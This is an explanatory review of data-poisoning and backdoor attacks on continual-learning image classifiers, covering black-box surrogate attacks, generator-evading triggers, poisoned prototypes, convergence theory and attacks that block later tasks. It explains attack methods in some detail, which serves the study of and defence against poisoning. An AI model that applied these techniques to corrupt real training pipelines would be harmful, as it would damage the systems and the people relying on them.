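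In Dark Experience Replay (DER), the scores stored with clean images after the attack may also be wrong. If the attack hits task 4 and the buffer holds 2,000 images, an operator who deletes the 200 or so poisoned images after task 6 would still have about 400 clean images from tasks 5 and 6 whose scores may be wrong.

### A black-box attack on six learners

Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, compared how well different exemplar-based learners withstand poison. Their attacker cannot see inside the target model or query it interactively, and gets only the labels it predicts, without any scores. The attacker therefore works with a surrogate:

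1. The attacker trains a surrogate network on other data. The target learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, while the surrogate learned photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, in classes relevant to each task. The two datasets had no images in common.
2. The attacker alters images so that the surrogate misclassifies them. One of the five techniques, MI-FGSM, repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, and carries over part of the direction from earlier steps.
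3. The attacker uses the altered images against the target, in the hope that they mislead it too.

The targets included plain replay and iCaRL. The DER that Perla and colleagues tested is expandable DER, since they cite Yan and colleagues. MEMO is similar but, for each task, adds new copies of only the network's later layers. FOSTER adds a module for the new classes and then uses distillation to compress the enlarged network. WA combines distillation with rescaling the classifier's weights for new classes, so that the model does not favour them.

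The table gives forgetting in percentage points. The second column shows the results for MI-FGSM with a small standard network, ResNet18, as the surrogate. The other columns are averages over all 20 combinations of technique and surrogate, calculated from the published results.

| Learner | MI-FGSM with ResNet18 | Average, separate data | Average, same data | Altered images misclassified (separate data) |
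|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 10.6 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 54% |
| Expandable DER | 6.2 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 48% |
| MEMO | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 48% |
| iCaRL | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 53% |
| FOSTER | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 51% |
| WA | −4.4 | −3.0 | −3.5 | 23% |

In the "same data" runs, the surrogate also trained on CIFAR-100. The averages differ from those with separate data by at most 1.3 points. By comparison, plain replay's results with separate data ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 depending on the technique and surrogate. Perla and colleagues conclude that separate data reveal the weaknesses better, partly because negative values were more common with the same data, but the number of negative values rises only from 28 to 29 of the 120 results. The safer conclusion is that an attacker without the training data does about as well as one who has it, so keeping the data secret offers little protection.

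iCaRL, FOSTER and WA all use distillation and forgot less than 3 points on average, while the three learners that do not rely on it forgot 7 or more. Distillation may help because it also ties the network to its earlier outputs on clean images, which would limit what the poisoned images can change. But the learners differ in other ways too, and Perla and colleagues did not test any one method with and without distillation.

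Freezing old extractors did not give expandable DER much protection. Its accuracy began to fall in the early tasks, so the method may have frozen extractors that were already damaged, if the altered images reached training. It also retrains the classifier on a balanced subset, which should help when the memory is clean but gives poisoned exemplars more influence.

It is unclear how much of the forgetting comes from the memory. The abstract describes the attack as targeting the exemplar set, but the supplement with the detailed results does not specify whether the altered images are added to the training data or placed directly in memory. If they are added to a task's training data, they act both through training on that task and through the memory, because these learners choose their exemplars from the task's data. The results are therefore good evidence that exemplar-based learners can be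 poisoned, but weak evidence about the memory's role.

Perla and colleagues don't separate the attack's effect from the forgetting that would occur without it, so ordinary forgetting could account for part of the gap between plain replay and WA. WA, iCaRL and FOSTER resisted the attack in the early tasks but lost accuracy in later ones, so WA's negative average does not show that it is immune.

The last column counts every altered image that the target misclassified, including any it would have misclassified unaltered. Class-incremental learners make many errors on clean CIFAR-100 images, so a rate of about 50% may overstate the effect of the alterations. The rate is also a poor measure of forgetting, since iCaRL misclassified almost as many altered images as plain replay but forgot less than a third as much.

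### Poisoning a generator

In generative replay, the operator trains a generator on each task's images and labels. During later tasks, the classifier trains on labelled synthetic examples from the generator alongside the new data.

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, exploited generators' loss of detail. Their attacker wants the classifier to do well on the poisoned task at first, so that the operator notices nothing, but to forget it after the original data are gone. The attacker can change only the current task's data and can't see the operator's classifier or generator, so the attacker trains substitutes for both.

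The attack uses a backdoor in which a small network generates a different faint trigger pattern to suit each image, changing up to 5% of its pixels. In the main experiments, the attacker added these triggers to 25% of the images and mislabeled them. Another 15% carried a trigger made for a different image and kept their correct labels, which trained the classifier to respond only to the trigger made for that image.

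During the current task, the classifier learns to misclassify only images that contain a matching trigger, so its accuracy on clean images stays high. The generator learns the images and their wrong labels but largely fails to learn the triggers. During the next task, it therefore produces images of the old classes with wrong labels and no trigger, and the classifier trains on these and begins to misclassify ordinary images. The attacker uses the backdoor only to cause forgetting and never needs to add a trigger at test time.

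The handwritten digits were split into five tasks of two classes each. Under the attack, the classifier reached nearly 100% accuracy on each task while learning it, then fell to around 25% on that task afterwards. With clean generative replay, accuracy on old tasks stayed high. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy on old tasks to 0%, the same as with no replay. Simply flipping 25% of the labels also did damage, but it pushed accuracy on the current digit task below 20% from the second task on, which an operator with clean test images would notice.

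The attack needs a fairly large share of the data. When Kang and colleagues reduced both kinds of altered image to 5%, accuracy on old digit tasks stayed above 70%. In a separate test at the same rate, the classifier had a different architecture from the attacker's substitute, and accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. An attacker who knows less about the classifier is unlikely to do more damage, so the second classifier was probably more vulnerable.

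Kang and colleagues also tested whether the generator loses the triggers. When 90% of its training images carried image-specific triggers, only about 40% of the images it produced did. A fixed white square appeared in the generated images at almost its original rate. A generator also easily reproduced shapes with random colours and positions, so random variation was not enough to make a trigger disappear; the pattern had to depend on the image.

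This attack would work differently on a memory of real images. An exact copy keeps the trigger together with the wrong label, so the classifier would continue to misclassify triggered images and classify clean ones correctly. A generator that reproduced its training data exactly would also preserve the backdoor, though Kang and colleagues point out that it would make their attack fail.

Plain label flipping can also badly damage a learner that uses generative replay. In *PACOL*'s experiments, the attacker added mislabelled images to the last two of five tasks of rotated digits. With 1% poison, the learner's accuracy on the first task fell from 93.3% to 49.6%, while EWC lost only 2.4 points at the same rate. Little of this drop can have come through the generator, because poison in the last task is never replayed and poison in the fourth is replayed only during the fifth. On CIFAR-10, 1% poison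 lowered generative replay's accuracy by just 1.4 points.

Later work suggests that better generators may preserve more poison. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. They put triggers on the images of one class without changing any labels, trained a diffusion model on the altered dataset and used its output to train a classifier. When they trained the diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, the backdoor carried over to the classifier, with attack success rates from about 60% to nearly 100%.

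Fine-tuning an existing diffusion model was less reliable. One standard attack, whose triggers vary from image to image, had a success rate of only 2.5%. Lu and colleagues found that such triggers were hard for the model to memorise, as Kang and colleagues had found with older generators. Lu and colleagues improved the attack by averaging the triggers into one pattern for the whole class. They did not test a continual learner, but an operator who switches to a diffusion model for replay might face lasting backdoors from fixed triggers and delayed forgetting from image-specific ones.

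### Poisoned prototypes

Exemplar-free methods store prototypes instead of images, and these prototypes could also carry poison. No published experiment appears to test this in a continual learner, so most of what follows is deduced from how prototypes work.

If a fraction *p* of a class's images are poisoned, the prototype is

(1 − *p*) · (mean of the clean images) + *p* · (mean of the poisoned images)

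If 10% of the 500 images are poisoned, the prototype moves a tenth of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. The learner averages all 500 images, so this shift doesn't depend on which images are sampled. A random selection of 25 exemplars, by contrast, could contain between zero and about five poisoned images. The prototype also stays in use for the rest of the sequence, and poisoned exemplars may too.

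The closest evidence comes from federated learning, in which many clients train models together without pooling their data. *BAPFL* (2025) analyses a system whose clients send class prototypes to a server, which averages them. A false prototype from a malicious client shifts the average, and the honest clients then train their features towards the shifted average. A false prototype could distort a continual learner's training on later tasks in a similar way. In the federated system, the honest clients' prototypes dilute the false one, but a continual learner that gets a whole class from one supplier has no other prototypes to average it with. However, the attacker in *BAPFL* sends the prototype directly, whereas a supplier of training data can only influence the prototype through the images.

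A prototype carries much less information than stored images, which limits the attacker. For a typical network, a prototype is a list of 512 numbers, while 20 small colour images take about 61,000. It contains no pixels, so the feature extractor is never trained on the attacker's pattern again after the poisoned task ends. In SSRE, the prototypes help sort new images but otherwise affect only the classifier.

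The lack of detail also makes poison harder for the operator to find. Someone looking through stored photographs would notice that they were all blurred or that a wolf was labelled "fox", but they couldn't check a list of feature averages this way. The operator can't remove the poisoned images' contribution either, because the average doesn't record which images produced it. Even clean prototypes go out of date as the model learns, so an unexpected prototype isn't clear evidence of an attack.

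## One poisoned task compared with many

Most of the experiments described so far poisoned a single task or the last few, but an attacker who supplies data regularly could poison many more. Hu and Duan analyzed mathematically how this affects a learner that penalizes weight changes. Under their assumptions, the damage from a fixed number of poisoned tasks fades as clean tasks accumulate, but an attacker who keeps poisoning a steady fraction of tasks can stop the learner from ever reaching the right weights. In their experiments, a version of iCaRL did better than EWC when the attacker shifted the data in a few tasks, and EWC did better when the attacker added noise throughout.

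### Frequency, size and shift

The theory covers learners that choose their weights after task *t* by minimizing

(average loss on task *t*) + ½ (*w* − *v*)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *v*)

*v* is the list of weights after the previous task, and the matrix *H* sets how strongly the learner penalizes each change. With importances on the diagonal of *H* and zeros elsewhere, the formula is the running-total form of EWC. LwF also fits the formula when the model is linear and uses squared error. Hu and Duan present the formula as general enough for any penalty method, but it doesn't quite fit the version of EWC with a separate penalty for each task, because that version also pulls towards the weights from earlier tasks, and it doesn't fit replay at all.

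The attacker adds a perturbation η to the data of a poisoned task. Three properties describe the attack:

- Frequency depends on *K*, the number of poisoned tasks among *T*. As before, *K* grows in proportion to *T* in a frequent attack and stays below a fixed number in an infrequent one.
- Size depends on *M*, the limit on the expected squared size of the perturbation to one task, E‖η‖² ≤ *M*. In a bounded attack *M* grows more slowly than *T*, and in an unbounded attack it grows at least as fast. A budget that grows like √*T* therefore still counts as bounded.
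- Shift depends on the split η = η̂ + η̃, where η̂ is the average change, given the data and the history so far, and η̃ is random and averages zero. The attack is shifted if η̂ is not zero.

By this definition, most attacks in earlier sections are shifted. Blurring images, or calculating one fixed change for each image, involves no randomness, so the whole change is η̂. Random label flips are shifted too. If the label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers the expected value for the correct class from 1 to 0.9.

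Frequency and size describe how an attack behaves as the task sequence gets longer, so a single experiment can't show which kind of attack it contains. Poisoning 10 of 100 tasks could be a complete infrequent attack or the start of a frequent attack that poisons every tenth task.

The earlier paper *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* instead uses timestamps to classify attacks by how far in advance they started and how long they lasted. It offers protection against any number of poisoned samples if the attack is short enough. An attacker who poisons only the first and last of 100 tasks has a *K* of 2, but the attack lasts for the whole sequence.

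### Attacks that rule out a guarantee

Convergence here means that the learner's error shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

| Tasks poisoned | Size | Shift | Result for penalty methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady fraction | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| A steady fraction | Unbounded | Shifted or zero-mean | No guarantee of convergence |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Shifted or zero-mean | Convergence, with a check that rejects suspicious tasks |
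| A steady fraction | Bounded | Zero-mean | Convergence |

The limit theorem shows that, for each of the two cases without a guarantee, there are learning problems on which no choice of *H* ensures convergence. This is a worst-case result, so a particular learner under such an attack may still do well.

Frequent shifts are hard to resist because they can look like legitimate new tasks. Suppose a supplier's photographs become darker. The supplier may have bought a new camera, in which case the model should adapt, or may be attacking the model. A penalty strong enough to stop the attack would also stop the model from adapting to a new camera. Waiting for more data doesn't help if the attacker also darkens the later photographs.

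The proof uses a simpler case, with one weight and tasks that are all alike. If the attacker adds Δ to every label, the learned weight converges to the true weight plus Δ. The only way to avoid this is a penalty so strong that the learner never gets rid of its starting error. For zero-mean noise, the learner does best by counting every task equally, which divides the variance of the noise by *T*. The squared error is then at least about *M*/*T*, so it does not shrink to zero if *M* grows in proportion to *T*.

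The theorem is no evidence that replay is safer than a penalty, because the attacker in this proof poisons every task. When every label contains the same shift, the data are identical to clean data from a problem with a different true weight. Training on all the tasks together would therefore give the same wrong answer, and a replay learner's memory would hold only shifted labels.

The proof is also less informative about an attacker who shifts only a tenth of the tasks. A learner that weights all tasks equally would end with an error of Δ/10, regardless of the sequence's length. A learner that could recognise the shifted tasks might reject most of them, and the attacker would then have to use shifts small enough to pass for ordinary noise. The resulting error could be negligible, even if it never reached zero.

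### Why a few poisoned tasks can fade

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan prove convergence in linear regression. The labels of task *t* are

*Y* = *X* *w*\* + noise

where *X* holds the inputs and *w*\* is a list of true weights that all tasks share. The attacker corrupts only the labels and leaves the inputs clean. Every direction in the space of weights must also get information from a steady fraction of the tasks. They argue that the linear case is informative about neural networks because very wide networks behave almost like linear models, and because many systems train only a final linear layer on top of a pretrained network.

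The learner uses an accumulating penalty together with a check that compares consecutive updates and rejects suspicious ones. The expected squared distance from the true weights is then of the order

*K*² / (ε*T*)

where ε is the accepted probability of ever flagging a clean task. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples this bound, and the sequence must be four times as long to make up for it.

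The rate follows from averaging. If poison moves one task's best weight by Δ, it moves the average over *T* tasks by Δ/*T*. If it moves the best weights of *K* tasks by Δ in the same direction, the squared error is *K*²Δ²/*T*². The check lets through perturbations with Δ² up to roughly *T*/ε, because a longer sequence needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. Substituting this bound gives a squared error of roughly *K*²/(ε*T*). If extreme noise values are rare enough, the threshold can be much lower, and *K* may then grow with the sequence as long as it grows more slowly than *T*.

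By the same arithmetic, a learner with an accumulating penalty would recover from a few attacks of fixed size even without the check. The attacks' contribution to the squared error falls as 1/*T*², faster than the error from ordinary noise, which falls as 1/*T*. The check matters when perturbations are enormous, because if Δ grew in proportion to *T*, the error of a learner without it would never shrink.

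For frequent, bounded, zero-mean noise, the accumulating penalty also converges without a check. The attack adds an error of about *M*/(*T*γ), where γ measures how much information each task carries about the direction the attacker chose. The attacker therefore does best to concentrate on directions about which the data contain little information. (A penalty designed for this attack can reduce the error further.)

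These guarantees apply poorly to class-incremental learning. In the six-task CIFAR-100 split, wolves appear only in task 4, so later tasks contain no examples that could correct what the model learned about them. This violates the condition that a steady fraction of tasks be informative, and without that condition the error does not converge even without an attack. This is probably the main reason Pawlak and colleagues found damage that lasted until the end of the sequence, although the theory predicts that the effect of a single attack fades.

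In neural networks, poisoning an early task can affect how later tasks are learned, although the averaging argument also implies that a poisoned task's position in a long sequence makes little difference. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ErrorEraser*, put wrong labels in only the first task of a CIFAR-10 sequence. They tested EWC, DER++ and HAT, which protects the parts of a network that earlier tasks use. The networks forgot the first task faster and learned the new task less well than networks trained on clean labels. Their predictions relied less on the animals' faces and more on other body parts and the background. The damage spread even though the networks were told which task each image came from, which made the setting easier than class-incremental learning.

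### The reversal between iCaRL and EWC

To test the theory, Hu and Duan shuffled the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and divided each dataset into 100 tasks of 500 images. Each task was a random sample rather than a set of new classes, with an average of five images per class for CIFAR-100 and fifty for CIFAR-10. No class disappeared from the stream, which matches the theory but makes forgetting a much smaller problem than in the six-task split.

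For CIFAR-100, the learners trained only a linear classifier on 768 features that a pretrained network extracted from each image. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. The table describes the two attacks on CIFAR-100.

| | A few shifted tasks | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the attacker may poison | 10 of 100 | All 100 |
| Change | 10 added to every feature | Zero-mean noise calculated against the learner |
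| Squared size per poisoned task | 38.4 million | At most 2,000 |
| Better learner | iCaRL version | EWC |

With ten shifted tasks, both learners improved more slowly than an unattacked learner, and the iCaRL version beat EWC on both datasets. Accuracy was less stable on CIFAR-10, which Hu and Duan attribute to the lack of pretrained features. The attack on CIFAR-100 may have been weaker than its size suggests, because it added the same amount to every feature regardless of class and so gave the classifier no false cue for telling classes apart.

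The iCaRL version did clearly worse than EWC when there was noise throughout the stream. This was tested on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. The published results are accuracy curves without a table of final values. Each plot has only one attack-free curve, so the plots don't show how much accuracy each learner lost to the attack. A replay learner with a small memory might have scored below EWC on this stream even with clean data.

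The ten-task attack is also a poor test of the guarantee for infrequent attacks. With *K* = 10 and *T* = 100, *K*²/*T* is 1, so the bound is no smaller than it would be for a sequence consisting of one poisoned task. The attacker also changed the features but not the labels, which differs from the theorem's setting.

### Testing the explanations

Hu and Duan credit clean exemplars for the iCaRL version's lead when only a few tasks were shifted, but their description of the experiment doesn't establish that the exemplars were clean. Herding updated the memory after every task, including the poisoned ones, and they mention no filter to keep poisoned images out. The memory held five images per class for CIFAR-100 (500 in total) and ten per class for CIFAR-10 (100 in total).

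But poison that entered the memory probably didn't stay long. Suppose herding chooses five images from a class's five old exemplars and five new images. In the simplified one-feature model of herding used earlier, a poisoned task would leave about two poisoned images among the five. The next clean task would leave one, and the task after that would leave none. Since the attacks came ten tasks apart on average, most exemplars would be clean most of the time.

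The explanation is therefore plausible for this experiment, but it depends on clean images of the same classes arriving later, which doesn't happen in class-incremental learning. Researchers could test the explanation by counting the poisoned exemplars after each task, or by repeating the run without storing exemplars from the poisoned tasks.

Hu and Duan argue that the iCaRL version was more sensitive to noise present throughout training because it had no penalty. In their formula, a larger *H* reduces the effect of a perturbation on the current update. After 50 similar tasks, the newest task has about a fiftieth of the total weight under an accumulating penalty, compared with half for a learner that trains on 500 new and 500 stored images.

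Short training still limited how far the replay learner's weights could move. It trained on about 1,000 images for ten passes in batches of 128, or 80 steps per task. At a learning rate of 0.0001, each weight could move by only about 0.008 per task. Zhao and colleagues' result on early stopping suggests that such short training acts somewhat like a penalty, so the two learners differed only in degree.

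Both results may come from how much past data each learner averages over. If 10 of 100 tasks are shifted by Δ, an equal average over all 100 ends up wrong by Δ/10. A replay learner with a short memory loses this error once clean data replace the poison. If every task instead has independent zero-mean noise, the equal average retains a hundredth of the noise variance. A learner that gives half its weight to the current task retains between a quarter and a half, depending on how many different tasks its exemplars come from.

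On this account, a larger memory should help the replay learner against noise even without a penalty, because it would average over more data. In the same idealized model, shifting all 100 tasks by the same amount would leave both learners equally wrong. EWC would then have an advantage only if the noise were both frequent and zero-mean. The experiments can't confirm this, because frequency, size and shift all changed together between the two attacks. Two further tests, one with ten noisy tasks and one with a small shift in all 100, would help separate their effects.

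### How much one pair of learners can show

Hu and Duan leave a theory of replay to future work, so the claim that replay is weaker under frequent noise rests on tests of one learner with one dataset and one small memory. The learner was a simplified iCaRL. Their description includes herding and joint training on old and new images, but not the original method's distillation, which limits how far the learner changes, much as a penalty does.

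Results from experiments where every task introduces new classes suggest the opposite. Kim and colleagues used sequences of five tasks with two classes each, and gave random wrong labels to a share of the images in every task. They compared EWC with plain replay from a randomly filled buffer, which held 300 images for the handwritten digits and 500 for CIFAR-10.

| Data and share of wrong labels | No protection | EWC | Plain replay |
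|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20% | 19.3% | 19.2% | 58.6% |
| Digits, 60% | 18.7% | 19.0% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 16.8% |

On the digits, replay's accuracy fell 31 points as the share of wrong labels rose from 20% to 60%, while EWC's barely fell. But EWC scored only 19%, which is no better than a learner with no protection and about what a network would score by recognising only the last two classes. Replay was still more accurate at both rates. On CIFAR-10, the differences were too small to favour either method. These results don't contradict Hu and Duan's, because random wrong labels are a shifted attack by their definition, but they do show that penalties don't always beat replay when corruption is frequent.

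Penalty methods also differ widely in how much accuracy they lose to false labels. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) compares three variants of EWC on CIFAR-100 with randomly flipped training labels, in tests where the model is told which task each image comes from. With 25% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 27.7% for the weakest variant, OPG-EWC, from 59.3% to 46.0% for EWC-DR, and from 59.8% to 53.2% for the paper's own method, IEWC. OPG-EWC calculates each weight's importance from the training labels, including the false ones. A mislabelled image tends to have a high loss and a large gradient, so a minority of wrong labels can distort which weights the penalty protects.

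## Poison aimed at tasks not yet learned

An attacker can corrupt the data for one task to make a later task, called the victim task, hard to learn, even if the victim task's own data are clean. Kluss and Bunzel call such poison a learning blocker. Their example is a cancer detector that learns new types of cancer as researchers discover them. An attacker who corrupts the data for one type might stop the detector from learning the next.

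They present their work as the first on attacks against plasticity. Pawlak and colleagues had already measured losses on later tasks after one corrupted task, but their attacker didn't target any particular later task.

### How a learner's protection can help the attacker

Take the one-weight model with a fixed penalty λ, where clean tasks pull the weight towards 0 and the poisoned task pulls it towards *p*. After *d* further clean tasks, the weight is

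*w* = *p* · λᵈ / (1 + λ)ᵈ⁺¹

With *p* = 10, the next task ends at 2.5 if λ is 1, but at only 0.83 if λ is 0.1 or 10. When the penalty is weak, training on the next task erases most of the poison, and a strong penalty keeps most of it out from the start. The leftover error is largest when λ equals *d*, so a moderately stable learner is the most vulnerable, but attackers who target later tasks do more damage to a more stable one.

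In this model, the victim task starts with an error that clean data will gradually remove. Distillation could do more harm by preserving the wrong association. Suppose the poisoned task contains foxes labelled "wolf" and the next task contains real wolves. Before training on the wolves, iCaRL records the old network's outputs for them. Because the network learned "wolf" from foxes, it might give a real wolf a score of only 0.2 for that label. If the program counts "wolf" as an old class because the label has appeared before, that 0.2 becomes the training target. The loss H(0.2, *g*) is smallest when the output *g* is 0.2, and no other term pushes it towards 1.

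iCaRL's class averages could cause a similar problem. Suppose foxes have a feature value of 0, wolves 10 and bears 14. If half the exemplars for "wolf" are foxes, their average is 5. A real wolf is then 5 away from the "wolf" average but only 4 away from the bear average, so iCaRL calls it a bear. Both examples are deduced from iCaRL's design. Kluss and Bunzel measured the resulting accuracy but did not trace its causes inside the learner.

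### Six attacks

Four of the attacks alter an earlier task and leave the victim's data clean. The two "coincident" attacks alter the victim task itself.

| Attack | Altered task | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Earlier task | Gives its images the victim's label | The victim's label |
| Image exchange | Earlier task | Replaces its images with the victim's and keeps the old labels | The victim's images |
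| Attraction, preceding | Task before the victim | Alters its images to resemble the victim's class | The model, the learning method and both tasks' data |
| Repulsion, preceding | Task before the victim | Alters its images to look less like the victim's class | The same |
| Attraction, coincident | Victim task | Alters its images to resemble the previous class | The model, the learning method, the victim's data and the previous label |
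| Repulsion, coincident | Victim task | Alters its images to look less like the previous class | The same |

Label exchange would be easy to notice, because a whole delivery of ship images would arrive labelled "truck" before the operator expected any trucks. With image exchange, the labels would look right, but anyone who opened the files would see that the images didn't match them.

The attraction and repulsion attacks make smaller changes, using projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves an image a small step in the direction that changes a chosen loss fastest, while keeping the total change within a limit. In the preceding attacks, it works as follows:

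1. The attacker copies the model and trains the copy on the task to be poisoned, then on the victim task.
2. The attacker uses the copy to calculate how each pixel of the earlier task's images affects the loss for the victim's label.
3. The attacker alters the images in up to 40 steps. Attraction keeps the version with the smallest loss for the victim's label, and repulsion keeps the version with the largest.
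4. The real model trains on the altered images and then on the clean victim task.

The coincident attacks need only one round of training on the copy. An attacker without the model could try to extract a close substitute, though Kluss and Bunzel did not test how well that works.

The published formula for the repulsion attacks uses the same step as attraction, which moves an image *towards* the other class. The two attacks differ only in which version the attacker keeps. If the code follows the formula, repulsion doesn't really push the classes apart.

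### The experiments

Kluss and Bunzel split the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten tasks of one class each. On MNIST, they ran only the two exchange attacks, and only against iCaRL, using 36 pairs of poisoned and victim tasks for the label exchange and 45 for the image exchange. On CIFAR-10, they ran all six attacks against iCaRL, DER and ER-ACE. The victim task there always came immediately after the poisoned or reference task, which gave eight pairs, from cars then birds to ships then trucks.

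For each pair, they averaged ten attacked runs and ten clean ones. They report 4,480 runs in total, although their breakdown adds up to 4,500. The CIFAR-10 result for each attack and learner is based on only eight pairs of classes in one fixed order.

ER-ACE is a replay method that leaves old classes out of the loss on new images, so that new data don't push down the old classes' scores. According to *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* (2023), this improves stability but can bring accuracy on new tasks close to zero late in a long sequence, even without an attack. In the extreme case of one class per task, the loss on new images covers only that class, so the class's probability is 1 for any image and the loss is always zero. ER-ACE can then learn the class only from images that have entered its memory, so it may have had little plasticity for an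 attacker to remove.

### When the victim's data are clean

The table shows how the attacks changed accuracy on the victim task in CIFAR-10, measured right after the learner trained on it.

| Attack | DER | ER-ACE | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Lower, by up to 40% | Much lower, except for one class | Much lower, except for one class |
| Image exchange | Higher for the first pair, then about the same | Lower for some pairs | Lower for some pairs |
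| Attraction, preceding | About the same | Slightly lower for five pairs, over 20% higher for one | Higher for five pairs, lower for three |
| Repulsion, preceding | Lower for four pairs, much higher for one | Mostly the same, much higher for one pair | Mostly the same; two clear rises and one clear fall |

Label exchange provides the strongest evidence that an attacker can stop a learner from learning a later task whose data is clean. On MNIST, it lowered iCaRL's accuracy on the victim digit for every pair tested, by up to 62 percentage points. The number of tasks between the poisoned task and its victim made no consistent difference.

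The reason label exchange works is less clear. The labels don't contradict each other, because a network can learn that both foxes and wolves are called "wolf", just as it learns one label for very different breeds of dog. The damage must therefore come from the learner's protection, from limited training or from how the program handles a label that appears in two tasks. The last possibility deserves a test, because Kluss and Bunzel needed several attempts to get around Avalanche's automatic sorting and checks before they could run this attack. Training a network on all the same data at once would help, because if it learned the victim class well, the false labels alone could not explain the loss.

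Image exchange creates a contradiction because the same pictures arrive first with one label and later with another. On MNIST, it did the most damage when nines replaced the zeros in the first task, lowering accuracy on nines by 60 points when the task containing them came last. In iCaRL, the exemplars for both "0" and "9" would then show nines, so the two class averages would nearly coincide. About half the nines would be labeled "0", which roughly fits the size of the drop.

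The attack was weaker when the two tasks were closer together. This might be because a smaller gap leaves less time to rehearse the wrong label, but the widest gap also requires poison in the first task, and each pair involves different digits. Kluss and Bunzel did not have time to try other task orders, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

On CIFAR-10, image exchange increased forgetting of the poisoned class by up to about 25% across the three learners. This doesn't show damage to older, clean classes. It may not even show much loss of knowledge about the poisoned class, because the learner never trained on a genuine picture of it. For example, if bird pictures replaced all the car pictures, any early success on real cars probably came from a tendency to give unfamiliar images the newest label. During the next task, the learner would tend to label real cars "bird" instead,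 and the measure would count those errors as forgetting.

The preceding attacks had small and mixed effects on the victim task. Kluss and Bunzel report that repulsion lowered accuracy on that task by up to 10%, but in some pairs accuracy rose by more than that. With so few pairs, these results are weak evidence that subtle changes to one task can keep a learner from learning the next. The attacks did much more harm to the task they altered, where repulsion lowered accuracy by up to 70%.

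Average forgetting was negative in the repulsion runs. Kluss and Bunzel take this as a sign that separating the classes can reduce forgetting, but a simpler explanation is that the learner never learned the altered class properly and so had little to forget.

### When the attacker alters the victim task itself

The coincident attacks reduced accuracy on the victim task to near zero for all three learners, with one exception under repulsion. DER had the most accuracy to lose, since it scored above 80% in the clean runs. These are the largest effects in the study, but they concern a learner that trains on altered images and is tested on clean ones. Pawlak and colleagues' buffer learner also scored zero on a task whose training images were all blurred. An attacker who can corrupt the victim task's own data doesn't need to act before that task arrives.

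The coincident attacks altered surprisingly few images, on average between 2,146 and 2,324 of the 5,000 in a task, depending on the attack and learner. Over half of each class should therefore have remained clean, yet Pawlak and colleagues found that leaving just 20% of a class clean made their blur attack much weaker. Calculated changes may be more effective than blur, but Kluss and Bunzel don't explain why the learners learned almost nothing from the clean images. Training only on those clean images would show whether they were enough to learn the class.

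The two coincident attacks also impaired what some learners had already learned. The attraction attack increased forgetting for ER-ACE and iCaRL in over 60% of the tasks, but not for DER. Under the repulsion attack, ER-ACE and iCaRL usually lost accuracy on the previous class too, even though its images were clean.

### Which DER the experiments ran

Kluss and Bunzel describe expandable DER, but they used the Avalanche library, whose DER is almost certainly dark DER. DER's resistance to attraction would be evidence that frozen extractors help only if the two researchers ran the expandable version.

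The evidence comes from the library's history. *Releases*, the change log kept by Avalanche's developer, ContinualAI, credits the user AlbinSou with adding DER in version 0.4.0. The same account hosts the code for *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* by Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues (2023). They built all their methods in Avalanche, including DER++, the variant of dark DER. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of avalanche-lib*, which runs to version 0.6.0, lists no second DER.

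The change log doesn't include the full name behind the abbreviation "DER", and the abbreviation alone isn't enough to identify the method. Code on Hugging Face, adapted from a different continual learning library, uses "DER" for the expandable network. Kluss and Bunzel could also have written their own version of expandable DER and run it inside Avalanche, but they don't mention doing so.

If they ran dark DER, its resistance to attraction needs another explanation, most likely its stored scores, many of which date from before the attack. In that case, the 40% loss under label exchange also would not show that an attacker can block a new task despite frozen extractors. Perla and colleagues did test expandable DER, but not with attacks aimed at later tasks.

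The name "dark DER" leaves some doubt about the settings because "DER" can also mean DER++, as it does in *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling towards Better Balance* (2025). The difference matters for label exchange because only DER++ replays the false labels.

### Learners without exemplars

Kluss and Bunzel tested no exemplar-free method. Distillation in LwF could preserve a false association in much the same way as in iCaRL, except that LwF's loss also includes the correct label. Suppose the old network gives a real wolf a probability *r* of being a "wolf", and the program treats the label as both old and new. If the only alternative is "not wolf", and ignoring LwF's softening step, the loss is smallest when the new probability is

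*q* = (1 + λ*r*) / (1 + λ)

With *r* = 0.2, this gives 0.6 when λ is 1 but only 0.27 when λ is 10, the value Pawlak and colleagues used for LwF. Strong distillation could therefore make the network misclassify most wolves. But LwF would not rehearse the mislabelled fox photographs, so it might lose the false association sooner than a learner that had stored them.

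## Backdoors and whether they survive later training

A network stores a backdoor's link between trigger and label in its weights, like anything else it learns. Parameter drift, the change in the weights from one task to the next, can therefore erase the backdoor, and a method that prevents forgetting may preserve it. How well the backdoor is preserved depends on what the method protects, because the clean data in later tasks don't contain the trigger.

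### What each kind of learner should keep

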